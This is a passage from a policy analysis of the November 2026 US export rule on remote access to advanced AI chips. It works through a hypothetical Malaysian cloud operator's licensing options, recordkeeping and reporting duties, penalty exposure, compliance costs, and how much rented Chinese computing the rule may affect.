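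Staffing explains part of the delay. Tom's Hardware reports that BIS has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff, and a 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews in late 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025) reports that BIS had not made a long-term workforce plan since 2016, despite a growing workload. Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* reports that both parties have protested proposed cuts to the bureau's budget.

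More staff wouldn't fix every delay. Several exporters in the CSIS survey said that applications for China seemed to stop at the final stage while BIS's leaders decided on policy. It is unclear whether BIS would treat a Chinese group's rental of chips in Malaysia the same way, since the chips stay outside China.

### The wait with 5, 50 or 500 covered customers

A rough estimate needs several assumptions:

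- BIS wants a separate application for every covered customer.
- The operator has already traced the customers' owners.
- Its staff file one application each working day from Monday 7 December 2026, with no holidays.
- BIS reviews the applications at the same time, and the extra work doesn't slow it down.
- Each review takes either 62 days, the 2025 average, or 210 days, the median for exporters to China in the CSIS survey.

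| Covered customers | Last application filed | Last decision after 62 days | Last decision after 210 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 December 2026 | 11 February 2027 | 9 July 2027 |
| 50 | 12 February 2027 | 15 April 2027 | 10 September 2027 |
| 500 | 3 November 2028 | 4 January 2029 | 1 June 2029 |

For an operator with five customers, nearly all of the delay is waiting for BIS. With 500 customers, most of it is preparing the applications, which the operator can speed up by spending more. A large cloud company with 500 customers that filed ten applications a day would finish on the same dates as an operator with 50 customers that filed one a day.

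The assumption about BIS's speed is the weakest one. One operator's 500 applications would add only 1.6% to the agency's yearly total. But if 20 companies each filed 500, BIS would have 10,000 more, or about four months' worth at its 2025 processing rate. Only some of its staff are reviewers who understand AI chips, so the queue for these applications could grow faster than that comparison suggests.

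### Services that were running before the rule

Data centers that were already above the threshold when BIS published the rule must obtain a license by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". This allowance covers the existing service, not deliveries of new chips. If customer A had been renting 800 chips since August, then with customer C's 150, the neocloud would have been supplying covered customers with 950 chips, or 15.04 million TPP.

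BIS doesn't explain what the restrictions would be. They could include refusing licenses for new chips or putting the operator on the Entity List. Either would hurt a neocloud that has to replace its chips every few years to stay competitive. An operator that continues without a license also risks penalties.

The deadline leaves operators little time to apply. An operator would have needed to file on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, to give BIS its full 90 days. If BIS takes 62 days, its 2025 average, the operator has to file by 17 December.

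Applying for a license is the only option that could let A keep all 800 chips. It also shows BIS that the operator took the deadline seriously. But an application still pending in February doesn't extend the deadline, so the operator needs another plan in case BIS hasn't decided by then.

Reducing supply is the most dependable plan, since the neocloud can do it without anyone's permission. Cutting A from 800 chips to 600 would bring the total for covered customers to 750 chips, just under the threshold. The neocloud could give the 200 chips back if it received a license. A would lose a quarter of its computing, possibly in the middle of a training run, so the contract has to allow the cut and the neocloud needs to warn A beforehand.

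Separating the sites suits an operator whose covered customers are each below the threshold but exceed it together. It could place them in data centers that don't share work or data, and no customer would lose chips. The operator can't put customer A's 800 chips at one site, because A exceeds the threshold by itself. It could put 400 at each of two sites, but A could no longer use all 800 for one training run, and BIS might see the split as an attempt to evade the rule. The engineering work could also take longer than the time left.

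Ending the service makes sense when the customer won't provide the documents or has little chance of a license. A parent company on the Entity List would be a strong reason to stop, because the Bureau of Industry and Security granted only 16 new licenses to listed companies in the last three quarters of 2025, and only for unusual situations such as winding down operations in sanctioned countries. The operator loses the income and may owe the customer damages, but it no longer has to monitor that customer or renew a license.

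The neocloud's best course is to apply now and cut A to 600 chips before 17 February if BIS hasn't decided. It should warn A immediately so that A can plan its training around the smaller number.

An operator that applies also gives BIS information about its past, so a lawyer should review that history before the operator files. If the chips themselves arrived without a license they needed, BIS's May 2026 guidance lets "bona fide operators" keep using them for now, but it doesn't define the term, as Holland & Knight (2026) point out. An operator shouldn't assume that a license for A's remote access would also fix a problem with the original shipment.

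### The January 2026 policy as a model

BIS hasn't published standard terms for § 744.24 licenses. The closest existing model is its January 2026 policy on selling H200-class chips to China. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An exporter that wants case-by-case review must certify, among other things, that:

- the sales won't delay orders from American customers
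- the total computing power of that product sent to China and Macau won't exceed half of what US customers have received
- the buyer has procedures to keep military users and other prohibited parties from gaining remote access
- an independent American laboratory will test every shipment

The conditions on remote users could easily be applied to a § 744.24 license, though those on supply and testing make little sense for chips already in Malaysia. The exporter must give BIS a list of any intended cloud users located in China or seven other countries, or with their headquarters or ultimate parent there. A § 744.24 license would need to cover more countries, since Country Group D:5 also includes places such as Myanmar.

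One condition bars a buyer that rents out the chips from transferring the weights of models trained on them to any user the application didn't disclose, unless BIS agrees. If BIS put the same condition in the neocloud's license, A couldn't send a finished model to its Hangzhou parent unless the application had named the parent as a recipient or BIS agreed. The condition would also seem to stop A from publishing its weights for anyone to download, as many Chinese AI companies do. The neocloud couldn't easily enforce the condition, because it might not know when A copies the weights elsewhere.

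The January policy appears to remain in effect, because neither BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of the rule's main changes mentions a withdrawal. The policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau, so the neocloud can't use it for A. An exporter that uses it may now also need to satisfy § 744.24, since more than 757 H200s in a Chinese company's data center would exceed the threshold.

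### Approving the operator in advance

Under the Data Center Validated End User program, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves a data center once, and exporters can then ship specified chips to it without a separate license for each order. BIS created the wider Validated End User program in 2007 and extended it to data centers in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* explains that operators meet strict security standards at the start in return for fewer individual licenses later.

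According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may ask for detailed information about customers, security and compliance procedures when it reviews a data center, and the host government must give assurances about the technology's safety. As of August 2026, BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* call for a record of, or a credible plan for, meeting security standards, obeying export rules and respecting human rights. An approved company must also have no ties to certain military users.

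In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule split the program into two kinds of approval. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes a "universal" approval that let companies from the United States and 17 other places build data centers in most of the world. Companies from elsewhere could get a "national" approval, which covered a single country. A US company with universal approval had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and tell BIS 180 days before chips went to a new site.

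The November 2026 rule withdrew the regulatory changes made by the AI Diffusion Rule, presumably including the split into universal and national approvals. The original data center program came from a separate rule, so it may still exist in its 2024 form. But the November rule also amended part 748, which contains the program's rules, so an operator should read the current § 748.15 and Supplement No. 10 before relying on the program.

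Even if the program survives, it may not help the neocloud with customer A. VEU approval has traditionally not allowed uses restricted by part 744 of the EAR, which includes § 744.24. Approval might therefore make it easier for the neocloud to receive chips for Japanese or Malaysian customers, but it might still have to apply for a license to serve A.

### Should BIS license customers or operators?

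The best argument for a license per customer is that the government may know things the operator can't. The neocloud can trace A to the Hangzhou group, but a company registry won't show whether the group also writes software for the Chinese military, which the Defense Department might know. Individual licenses also let BIS refuse one customer, or limit what it may do, without closing the whole data center.

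This argument is much weaker for small customers. The government is unlikely to have intelligence on a Shenzhen game studio that rents 60 chips, so its reviewers would mostly reread documents the operator had already checked. Cloud customers also come and go faster than BIS can review them. A studio that needs 60 chips for three months may have finished its project or found another supplier before the license arrives.

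Approving operators would save most of that work and reward good monitoring, since an operator that might lose its approval would have a strong reason to report a doubtful customer. BIS has shown that it will withdraw approvals. In 2025, the interagency committee that runs the VEU program removed three chip plants in China, belonging to Intel, Samsung and SK hynix, according to a BIS notice. This also makes approval risky to rely on, because an operator could lose it after a policy change in Washington and have to seek dozens of licenses at once.

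A bigger objection is that the operator earns money from every customer it accepts. A standard strict enough to offset that incentive would probably favor large cloud companies, which can afford the security work and already have compliance staff. BIS would also be trusting those companies with the judgment that § 744.24 was meant to bring under BIS's control.

BIS could combine individual licenses with operator approval. It could require an individual license for any corporate group that rents more than 12 million TPP, and let approved operators serve smaller covered customers if they keep the ownership files and report the totals. A's 800 chips would still get a full review, but the game studio and the 500 customers with one server each would not need one. The neocloud would have to apply for approval as well as for A's license, but would not have to file again each time C found a small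 covered user.

This would work only if BIS inspected the approved operators properly. It completed 1,840 checks abroad in fiscal year 2025, and 1,786 of those were visits after shipment, which mainly confirm that goods are where they should be. To inspect a cloud operator, BIS would also need staff who can compare its customer files with its access logs and bills.

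## Records, reports and penalties

A BIS inspector who visits the Malaysian neocloud in 2029 may ask what it knew about customer A in 2026. The reviewer who traced A's owners may have left by then, so the company will have to answer from its files. The EAR already required companies to keep records of chip transactions before § 744.24 existed. The regulations don't generally require a company to report its own violations, but not disclosing a serious one can raise the penalty.

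### What a company must keep

BIS's *Part 762* requires companies to keep records of exports from the United States, known reexports and in-country transfers of the exported items, and other transactions subject to the EAR. The duty covers related records that a company "made or obtained", including contracts, correspondence, notes, memoranda and financial records. This would include the message in which the logistics company's manager mentioned a head office in Shenzhen. A few kinds of records are exempt, such as sales summaries and those on a customer's credit status.

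The duty to keep records also covers failed negotiations. A company can discard the record of a simple inquiry it turned down, unless a reasonably prudent exporter would have thought the proposed deal likely to lead to a violation. The neocloud should therefore keep its file on the Singapore software company that refused to name its Cayman Islands owner, even though that company never became a customer.

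Part 762 applies to companies abroad if another provision of the EAR requires them to keep records. A foreign operator could argue that no provision does, but that argument would be weak if the operator holds a BIS license or transfers controlled chips. The November 2026 rule also amends part 762, so operators should check the current text for new duties.

The company must keep each record for five years from the latest of several events, including the item's export from the United States, any known reexport, in-country transfer or diversion, and the end of the transaction. For a rental, the latest of these is normally the day the customer's access ends.

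A company that keeps copies instead of originals needs a system that preserves the first version of each document and records every later change, who made it and when. An ordinary shared folder, where anyone can overwrite a file, would not qualify. If the company stores the copies as digital images, it must be able to find everything about a transaction by a party's name, a country or a document number.

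BIS can ask a company in the United States for its records, issue a subpoena if the company doesn't cooperate, and have a federal court enforce the subpoena. A company abroad must produce its records on request and at its own expense. The regulation doesn't mention a subpoena for companies abroad, but BIS can make it harder for an uncooperative company to get more chips.

Once BIS or another US agency asks for a record, even informally, the company can't destroy it without the agency's written permission. This applies even after the five-year retention period has ended. The neocloud's compliance staff therefore need a way to stop automatic deletion on the day a request arrives.

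### A file for customer A

Suppose BIS licenses the neocloud to supply A with 800 chips in March 2027, and the rental ends on 31 December 2028. The file would contain:

| Part of the file | Contents |
|---|---|
| Ownership evidence | Registry extracts, the Cayman company's register, the shareholders' agreement, the Hangzhou group's annual report and a dated ownership chart |
| Certifications | The director's first certificate, the corrected one and the director's explanation of the error |
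| Red-flag decisions | Each concern, the evidence that resolved it, and the name of the person who decided and when |
| Allocation log | How many chips A could start at each site, every change and who approved it, and the running total for all covered customers that day |
| License | The application, the license and its conditions, reports sent to BIS and all correspondence |
| Contracts | The signed contract, amendments, invoices and any notice reducing or suspending service |

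The neocloud should keep the misleading certificate along with the corrected one, to show that its own checks caught the mistake. If the file held only the corrected version, it could look as if someone had altered the record. The reviewer should also save dated copies of web pages and registry entries, because they may have changed by the time an inspector looks them up in 2029.

A company that applies through SNAP-R doesn't have to keep its own copies of what it submitted. The neocloud should keep them anyway, since its staff will need to know exactly what it told BIS about A.

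The neocloud must keep this file until at least 31 December 2033. If it sells A's old servers to another Malaysian company in June 2030, that sale is a later in-country transfer of the same chips, so on a literal reading it must keep the file until June 2035. An allocation record from March 2027 would then be more than eight years old. The simplest approach is to set the deletion date only after the neocloud no longer has the hardware.

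American operators may need to keep some records even longer. Since March 2025, the Treasury office that administers sanctions has required them to keep sanctions-related records for ten years, and one customer's file can be relevant to both sanctions and export-control rules.

### Why usage logs are awkward to keep

Engineers use logs to fix faults, so many systems delete them after a few weeks or months. The allocation log is small enough to keep indefinitely. Even if customers changed their allocations 200 times a day, five years of changes would come to only 365,000 lines.

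More detailed measurements need widely varying amounts of storage. If the neocloud recorded nine readings a second from each of its 2,000 chips, at four bytes per reading, it would have about 11 terabytes after five years, which fits on one large hard drive. A current probe that takes ten million readings a second, at two bytes each, would produce 1.7 terabytes a day. Probes on every chip would produce about 3,500 terabytes a day, far too much for the neocloud to keep for years.

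Part 762 makes no clear exception for raw machine data, and its list of records to keep ends with a broad category of other records about the transaction. An operator that saves a probe's recording and then deletes it could therefore break the recordkeeping rules. It is safer to have the probe's software calculate the result immediately and never save the recording. If an alert leads to a decision about a customer, the operator should save the result and the evidence the reviewer used.

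The legal duty to keep logs is also uncertain for ordinary rentals. Under BIS's old opinions, renting computing time to a Japanese bank isn't subject to the EAR, so part 762 may not cover the bank's usage. The neocloud still needs the evidence it used to classify the bank as outside the control, because BIS could otherwise question why the neocloud left the bank out of the running total.

Record-keeping duties conflict with privacy law when the records identify people, because European and Malaysian law both require companies to delete personal data they no longer need. To reduce the conflict, an operator could keep a company's chip allocations for the full period but delete individual employees' network addresses sooner, provided the addresses aren't part of a record that part 762 covers. If an employee of a European customer asks the operator to erase personal data that BIS has requested,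 the operator may be able to refuse because it needs the data for a legal claim, but it should get local advice first.

Handing records to BIS can also conflict with foreign law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign agency's demand is not by itself a legal ground for sending personal data abroad unless an international agreement supports it, though the company may have another ground. China's Data Security Law bars organizations in China from giving data stored there to foreign law-enforcement bodies without approval from Chinese authorities.

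The neocloud should therefore collect A's ownership documents before the rental starts, keep them in Malaysia and get A's written consent to show them to BIS. This works only if A can lawfully send the documents and give that consent. If a law later prevents the neocloud from producing a record, it should tell BIS which record it is withholding and why, because ignoring the request would look like concealment. It may be able to offer a redacted version.

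### What an operator must report

| Report | Required? | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that a license demands | Yes | In force for companies with such licenses |
| Important changes to what an applicant told BIS | Yes | In force |
| Reports for the recommender and US-headquarters exclusions | Yes, to use the exclusion | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| The operator's own violation | No general duty, but deliberate silence can raise the penalty | In force |
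| A customer's suspected misuse | No general duty | A bill would make voluntary reports easier |

A license for customer A might require a report every three months on how many chips A used and who had access. A late report violates the license even if A has followed every other condition. The neocloud should put someone in charge of each report and take the figures from the allocation log, so that what it sends BIS matches its files.

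The EAR also treat statements to BIS as continuing, so a company has to correct them when an important fact changes. If the Hangzhou group sold A to a company in Beijing while the application was pending, the neocloud would have to report the sale without waiting for BIS to ask.

### Disclosing a violation

Suppose the neocloud has no license yet, and in January 2027 an engineer mistakenly raises A's account limit from 600 chips to 900. Compliance staff notice two weeks later. The company knew that A was a covered customer, and its system showed the 900 chips, so BIS could reasonably conclude that the company had the knowledge § 744.24 requires.

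The neocloud should cut the limit immediately and consider a voluntary self-disclosure. BIS's *§ 764.5 Voluntary self-disclosure* separates minor or technical violations from all others. A company can report a minor or technical violation, such as losing records in a flood, in a short account, and can combine several from the same quarter. BIS generally resolves these within 60 days with no action or a warning letter.

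A violation is "significant" if it involves an aggravating factor, such as recklessness or harm to national security. Giving a Chinese group more advanced computing than the rule allows could well qualify, even by accident. A company that isn't sure which group applies should use the procedure for significant violations:

1. It notifies BIS as soon as possible, with a brief description and a contact person.
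2. It reviews its transactions, preferably going back five years.
3. It sends a full account, with supporting documents, within 180 days of the notification, unless BIS grants an extension.
4. An authorized official certifies that the account is true to the best of that person's knowledge.

Senior managers must know about the disclosure and authorize it. It also has to reach BIS before a US agency has learned substantially the same facts from someone else and opened an inquiry. An operator that investigates for six months before sending its first notice could lose the credit if a former employee reports the problem in the meantime.

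Disclosure doesn't guarantee leniency, and BIS can still refer the case for criminal prosecution. But if a company finds a significant apparent violation and decides not to disclose it, BIS treats the decision as an aggravating factor.

Disclosing the violation to BIS also lets the neocloud ask for permission to keep using the servers involved. Without that permission, it could commit a second violation under General Prohibition Ten by continuing to run servers that it knows were involved in the first. The permission wouldn't excuse the original violation or replace a license for A.

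A company that didn't commit the violation can make the same request. For example, a landlord that learns of a tenant's unlicensed transfer can notify BIS and ask whether it may keep housing the machines.

### Reporting a customer

An American cloud company that suspects a customer of misusing its chips may have trouble telling the government. *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), a news report by IANS, describes a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced on 26 June. Its sponsors say that existing law, presumably the Stored Communications Act of 1986, prevents companies from disclosing customers' content or records to the government. The bill would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries.

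The Cloud Security Act doesn't appear to have advanced since its introduction, so the existing restrictions still apply. Moolenaar said it would require companies to verify their users' identities, but the report describes the bill only as permitting disclosure. That description doesn't support reading it as a new duty to identify users.

A provider can solve part of the problem now through its contracts, because the 1986 law allows disclosure with a customer's consent. It could require customers to agree that it may send account records to BIS when it suspects an export violation. A reseller would need the same consent from its own users.

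A provider that reports a customer must still decide whether to keep supplying it. The report would be evidence that the provider had a suspicion, so continuing to supply the customer without resolving that suspicion would be risky. That risk could discourage providers from reporting weak suspicions. Congress could reduce this problem by giving providers limited protection while BIS considers a report, as long as they don't increase the customer's access.

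### How large the penalties can be

The maximum civil penalty under the Export Control Reform Act is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Thompson Hine's *Department of Commerce Adjusts Levels of Civil Monetary Penalties for 2025* (2025) gives the fixed amount. That amount usually rises each year with inflation, but Baker McKenzie reports that the White House budget office canceled the 2026 adjustment. For a willful violation, the act allows a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

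BIS's settlement guidelines, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766*, start from a base amount that depends on whether the case is "egregious" and whether the company disclosed it. For a lease of American items, the transaction value is generally the value of the lease. A cloud rental isn't exactly a lease, but a lease is probably the closest comparison.

At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip per hour, A's 900 chips would cost $756,000 for two weeks and $19.7 million for a year. If BIS used the whole rental as the transaction value, the highest base penalties would be:

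| Case | Two weeks | One year |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious, disclosed | $378,000 | $9.9 million |
| Not egregious, not disclosed | $756,000 | $19.7 million |
| Egregious, disclosed | $756,000 | $19.7 million |
| Egregious, not disclosed | $1.5 million | $39.4 million |

BIS then adjusts the amount for the circumstances. At this price, twice the rental's value exceeds the fixed $374,474 after about three and a half days, so the fixed amount hardly matters for large rentals.

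BIS might instead argue that the neocloud transferred the chips themselves, and base the maximum penalty on their market value. If each H200 were worth $30,000, the 900 chips would be worth $27 million, and the maximum would be $54 million even for the two-week mistake. The neocloud would have a good argument that this was excessive, because it kept the chips and earned only the rent.

### Civil liability without knowledge

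BIS said in a 2016 rule that it can impose administrative penalties even without willful intent. But an operator without knowledge, as the EAR define it, doesn't violate § 744.24.

If the neocloud knows that A has a Chinese parent and knowingly gives A 900 chips, the neocloud violates § 744.24 even if nobody there has heard of the section. It would be liable for a civil penalty, but prosecutors would need to prove willfulness to convict it of a crime.

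Other violations don't depend on knowledge in the same way. The neocloud could be liable if it sold old servers to a Malaysian competitor without the license required for that country, or failed to keep required records. Once it has a license for A, it could also breach a condition by accident, such as if a software fault gave A more chips than the license allowed.

A compliance program can reduce a company's penalty, but it doesn't give the company immunity. BIS looks at whether the program existed when the violation happened, whether it suited the company's risks and whether it found the problem. A well-written manual won't help much if salespeople could increase a customer's access without anyone checking. BIS also gives credit for stopping the conduct, finding the cause and improving the controls.

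The program can count against a company that ignores it. If the neocloud's compliance staff report A's 900 chips internally and a manager decides not to tell BIS, the neocloud loses the benefit of disclosure and creates evidence that it deliberately withheld the information.

BIS also considers whether it would probably have granted a license. This might help an operator whose covered customers were 100 small online businesses. It would help less with A, because case-by-case review does not guarantee approval. In less serious cases, BIS can require training and other improvements instead of a fine.

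### Losing access to chips

BIS can also cut off a company's supply of chips. BIS's *Part 764* allows the agency to revoke licenses, and to issue a temporary denial order when it needs to prevent an imminent violation. Such an order bars a company from transactions subject to the EAR. BIS can issue one without first hearing from the company and can renew it, for up to 180 days at a time.

In the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens foreign persons involved in evasion with Entity List designations and "temporary export prohibitions." The summary doesn't explain the second term, which could mean temporary denial orders or something new. These threats appear in a passage about countries that tolerate evasion, which also mentions lowering such a country's status in the export-control system.

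BIS can add a company to the Entity List without first winning a penalty case, as Megaspeed's listing showed. The neocloud could therefore dispute a fine for years but lose access to new chips and repairs much sooner. This gives BIS considerable power over operators outside the reach of American courts and makes its mistakes especially harmful to them.

### Cases involving weak customer checks

BIS's recent large settlements concern software and chipmaking equipment, not rented computing, but the failures behind them are relevant to cloud operators. In 2025, Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design tools, agreed to a $95 million BIS penalty for exports to companies on the Entity List, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. Cadence also pleaded guilty in a related criminal case, and the combined penalties exceeded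 $140 million.

One of the customers was China's National University of Defense Technology, which the United States had put on the Entity List in 2015. Cadence recorded the university under the name of a supposedly separate company, Central South CAD Center. According to the Justice Department, a sales manager in China told colleagues to use the alias in English and to write the university's name only in Chinese characters.

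A screening program that searched only for the English alias could have missed the university, but some of Cadence's staff knew who the customer was. The neocloud had a milder form of this problem, because a salesperson knew about the logistics company's head office and told nobody.

In a smaller case that more closely resembles § 744.24, Exyte Management paid $1.5 million for failing to prevent in-country transfers to listed companies. A cloud operator could make a similar mistake with chips it has already installed.

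Free Press Journal reports that Peters, a BIS official, argued that current fines are too low. The agency had just announced a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, which Peters called a statutory maximum. If the maximum was twice the value of the transactions, they were worth about $126 million. Fines on that scale would bankrupt many neoclouds, so BIS would probably find it easier to deter operators with them than to collect them.

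### Were earlier rentals legal?

In the November 2026 rule, BIS also made claims about earlier deployments that Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". The dispute matters because a company that applies for a license by February may also have to explain years of past rentals.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presents the new control as a "logical extension of existing controls". BIS says in the preamble that companies already needed a license to export or transfer advanced chips "for" covered entities. It could argue that this included chips bought for a Chinese tenant, even if a Malaysian company owned them. In its announcement, BIS likewise said it wanted to stop companies from using remote computing to get around "existing restrictions".

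The case for the operators starts with BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* bases on them its view that US export controls did not bar such rentals before the rule. BIS calls the restrictions "new" in its summary of the rule. Latham & Watkins quote Senator McCormick, a sponsor of the Remote Access Security Act, who went further and said BIS had "no authority to require a license".

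McCormick was promoting a bill, so the remark is weak evidence of what the law meant. BIS's opinions are much better evidence, although Latham & Watkins notes that the opinions depended on particular facts and didn't cover every cloud arrangement. The 2009 opinion concluded that a provider of computing power wasn't the exporter when its user exported the resulting data, but it doesn't settle who needed a license to deliver a rack of chips that a Chinese company had effectively ordered.

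For ordinary rentals, the operators have the better argument. Suppose the neocloud bought 2,000 H200s for general use in 2025 and rented 800 of them to A a year later. It followed the view BIS had published and the industry had relied on for years. A court would also be reluctant to let BIS punish a company that had no fair warning of its new interpretation.

BIS would have a stronger case if A had chosen the chips, promised to rent all of them before the neocloud ordered them, and controlled the servers after delivery, because the neocloud might then look like a buyer acting for A. The case would be stronger still if the neocloud had hidden A's role from the supplier or known that A was training models for military intelligence.

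The 90-day allowance for existing services suggests that BIS doesn't plan to punish every earlier rental. It isn't an amnesty, however.

The lawyer who reviews the neocloud's history before it applies for a license should also look at what the neocloud promised A. If the lawyer concludes that the earlier rental was lawful, the neocloud should keep the written advice so that it has a good answer if BIS later accuses it of deliberately hiding a violation. If the review finds a probable violation, the neocloud should decide before applying whether to disclose it, because the application could prompt BIS to open an inquiry before the neocloud discloses.

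## What compliance costs and how much restricted use it can stop

An operator can add up what it spends on tracing owners, metering chips and storing files. The benefit is harder to measure, because a Chinese company that gives up on renting chips leaves no record. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026), a CSIS analysis published two days after BIS released the November 2026 rule, discusses the implications for both industry and competition with China.

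The costs below come from duties in force since 19 November 2026. The Remote Access Security Act would add to them only if Congress passed it and BIS then wrote regulations.

### What the example operator would spend

In its November notice on the Affiliates Rule, BIS estimates that the paperwork takes half an hour for each license application, plus less than a minute for keeping records for five years. At that rate, ten applications a year would take one person about five hours. These estimates leave out the work of tracing owners.

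BIS did not analyze the effect on small companies in that notice either, because the law requires such an analysis only when an agency must propose a rule before issuing it. The November 2026 rule also took effect without a proposal, so the same exemption probably applies.

Industry complaints about cost also deserve some skepticism. SIA (2024), the trade association of American chipmakers, asked BIS to consider "regulatory complexity, uncertainty, and burden" when revising its October 2022 chip controls. SIA's members sell the chips those controls keep from Chinese buyers, so they would want looser rules even if compliance cost nothing.

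The table shows the Malaysian neocloud's estimated costs in an ordinary year, assuming it has 30 employees, rents out 1,500 of its 2,000 H200s all year at $2.50 per chip per hour, and files one license application. The salaries and fees are round guesses.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance manager | One full-time post | $110,000 |
| Reviewer | One full-time post | $50,000 |
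| Engineer for metering and logs | A quarter of an $80,000 post | $20,000 |
| American export lawyers | 150 hours at $900 | $135,000 |
| Ownership database | One subscription | $40,000 |
| Registry extracts and translations | 40 checks at $500 | $20,000 |
| Outside audit of customer C | One a year | $25,000 |
| Total | | $400,000 |

Compliance takes about 1.2% of the neocloud's $32.9 million in rent. Doubling every guess would raise that to 2.4%. If the neocloud passed the whole cost on to the covered customers, who use 750 chips, their price would rise by about 6 cents per chip-hour. The first year would cost more because the neocloud must also build the metering system and question all its existing customers.

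The neocloud loses far more from chips it can't rent out than it spends on compliance. Each H200 earns $21,900 a year at the assumed price, so suspending the Dubai reseller's 50 chips would cost $1.1 million a year, nearly three times the compliance budget. Waiting for a license to rent Customer A 200 more chips would cost $744,000 in revenue if the review took 62 days, BIS's average in 2025, and $2.5 million if it took the 210 days that exporters to China reported. The neocloud would avoid these losses if other customers rented the chips, but with 500 chips already idle, it probably can't count on that.

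Higher borrowing costs can also exceed the cost of compliance. If the 2,000 chips are worth $60 million and the neocloud borrowed all of it, one extra percentage point of interest would add $600,000 a year. Three days before BIS released the rule, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reported that bankers said they had halted about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers. The smuggling investigation and the expectation of new controls were therefore enough to alarm the banks.

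### Large cloud companies and small ones

The neocloud has to add two people to a staff of 30. A large cloud company already employs export lawyers and owns screening software, and it can spread the rest of the cost over much more revenue. If it rented out 200,000 H200s at the same price, it would take in $4.4 billion a year, and even a $10 million compliance budget would be about 0.2% of its revenue.

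The large company has more customers to check, though, and the number of licenses it needs could grow quickly. In the earlier example of 500 covered customers with one server each, it would need 406 licenses if BIS counts customers together. At 40 hours of staff time per application and $100 an hour, the applications would cost about $1.6 million. The company can afford this, but it might well turn away a Shenzhen startup renting eight chips rather than spend $4,000 on an application.

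A company with 757 H200s or fewer can't cross the threshold in § 744.24, whoever its customers are, unless its site is linked to someone else's. It still has the older duties on military uses and hardware deliveries. Compliance costs are therefore highest, relative to income, for operators just large enough to cross the threshold. An operator with 1,000 H200s, all rented, would spend 1.8% of its income on the same $400,000 program.

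American companies have a further advantage in the five countries where chips now need a license because, as Stan notes, they file monthly reports instead of getting a license. The reports are a nuisance, but a foreign competitor may wait months for permission to install any chips.

### How much computing is at stake

IAPS estimates that Chinese companies could be renting at least 670,000 H100 equivalents, which would add about 60% to China's advanced AI computing. That implies about 1.1 million H100 equivalents from other sources. The rented chips would have a combined TPP of about 10.6 billion, or 884 times the threshold. The estimate rests on press and analysts' reports, and IAPS does not break it down by country, so it is not a measurement of what § 744.24 controls.

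Some of this computing comes from very large deals. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, cites a Barron's report that Tencent had secured the use of 15,000 Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese cloud provider (ARI, 2026). If those chips are as fast as B200s, they total 540 million TPP, 45 times the threshold. Japan isn't one of the five countries that now need a license for every shipment, so § 744.24 is the relevant part of the rule. It should work well against a deal like this one, because both companies are well known and neither was hiding anything.

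Malaysia illustrates how many AI chips Chinese companies could keep renting without a license. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the country has 117 approved data center projects. If all of them operated, none were linked, and each supplied covered customers with 757 H100s, they would supply 88,569 in total, or 13% of the reported total. Real figures would be lower because some projects are unfinished and others have no AI chips.

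That calculation applies the threshold to all covered customers combined. If BIS instead applies it to each customer, eight Chinese groups could each rent 757 chips at each of the 117 sites, for a total of more than 700,000. The rule could therefore allow a small part of today's reported rentals or all of them, depending on whether BIS combines customers, which is still unresolved.

Scattered chips are less useful than the same number in one cluster. A company can use them to answer customers' questions or run many small experiments, but training one large model across dozens of sites is slow and difficult. Networking the sites to make training easier might turn them into "linked data centers", whose computing power BIS adds together.

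A single site below the threshold can train a serious model. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 (2024) gives a total of 2.788 million chip-hours for the full training run of V3, which was then among the best Chinese models. The run used H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. On 757 H100s, it would take about five months and cost about $7 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. These figures exclude DeepSeek's earlier experiments, and two years later V3 is no longer close to the frontier. But better training methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given level of ability, so the threshold will permit more capable models each year unless BIS lowers it.

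Some sources of computing seem to fall entirely outside the control. Chinese companies can probably still rent large clusters inside the United States, and they may be able to buy answers from a finished AI service abroad. Some large rentals will also continue under license. The rule will therefore probably remove only part of what Chinese companies rent. Losing all of the reported 670,000 H100 equivalents would cut China's total computing, including rented chips, by about 38%. The 60% figure is higher because it compares the rented chips with only China's other computing.

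### How well private firms check their customers

Section 744.24 relies on operators to find the Chinese companies that don't identify themselves. The best evidence on how private firms do this kind of work comes from firms that set up companies for clients.

For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries, asking for help setting up an untraceable company. International standards tell firms that set up companies to establish who the real owner is, normally with certified identity documents. The researchers randomly varied the emails. Some consultants claimed to come from low-risk countries, and others from places known for corruption or places associated with terrorism. Some emails mentioned the standards or the penalties for ignoring them, and others offered extra money for confidentiality.

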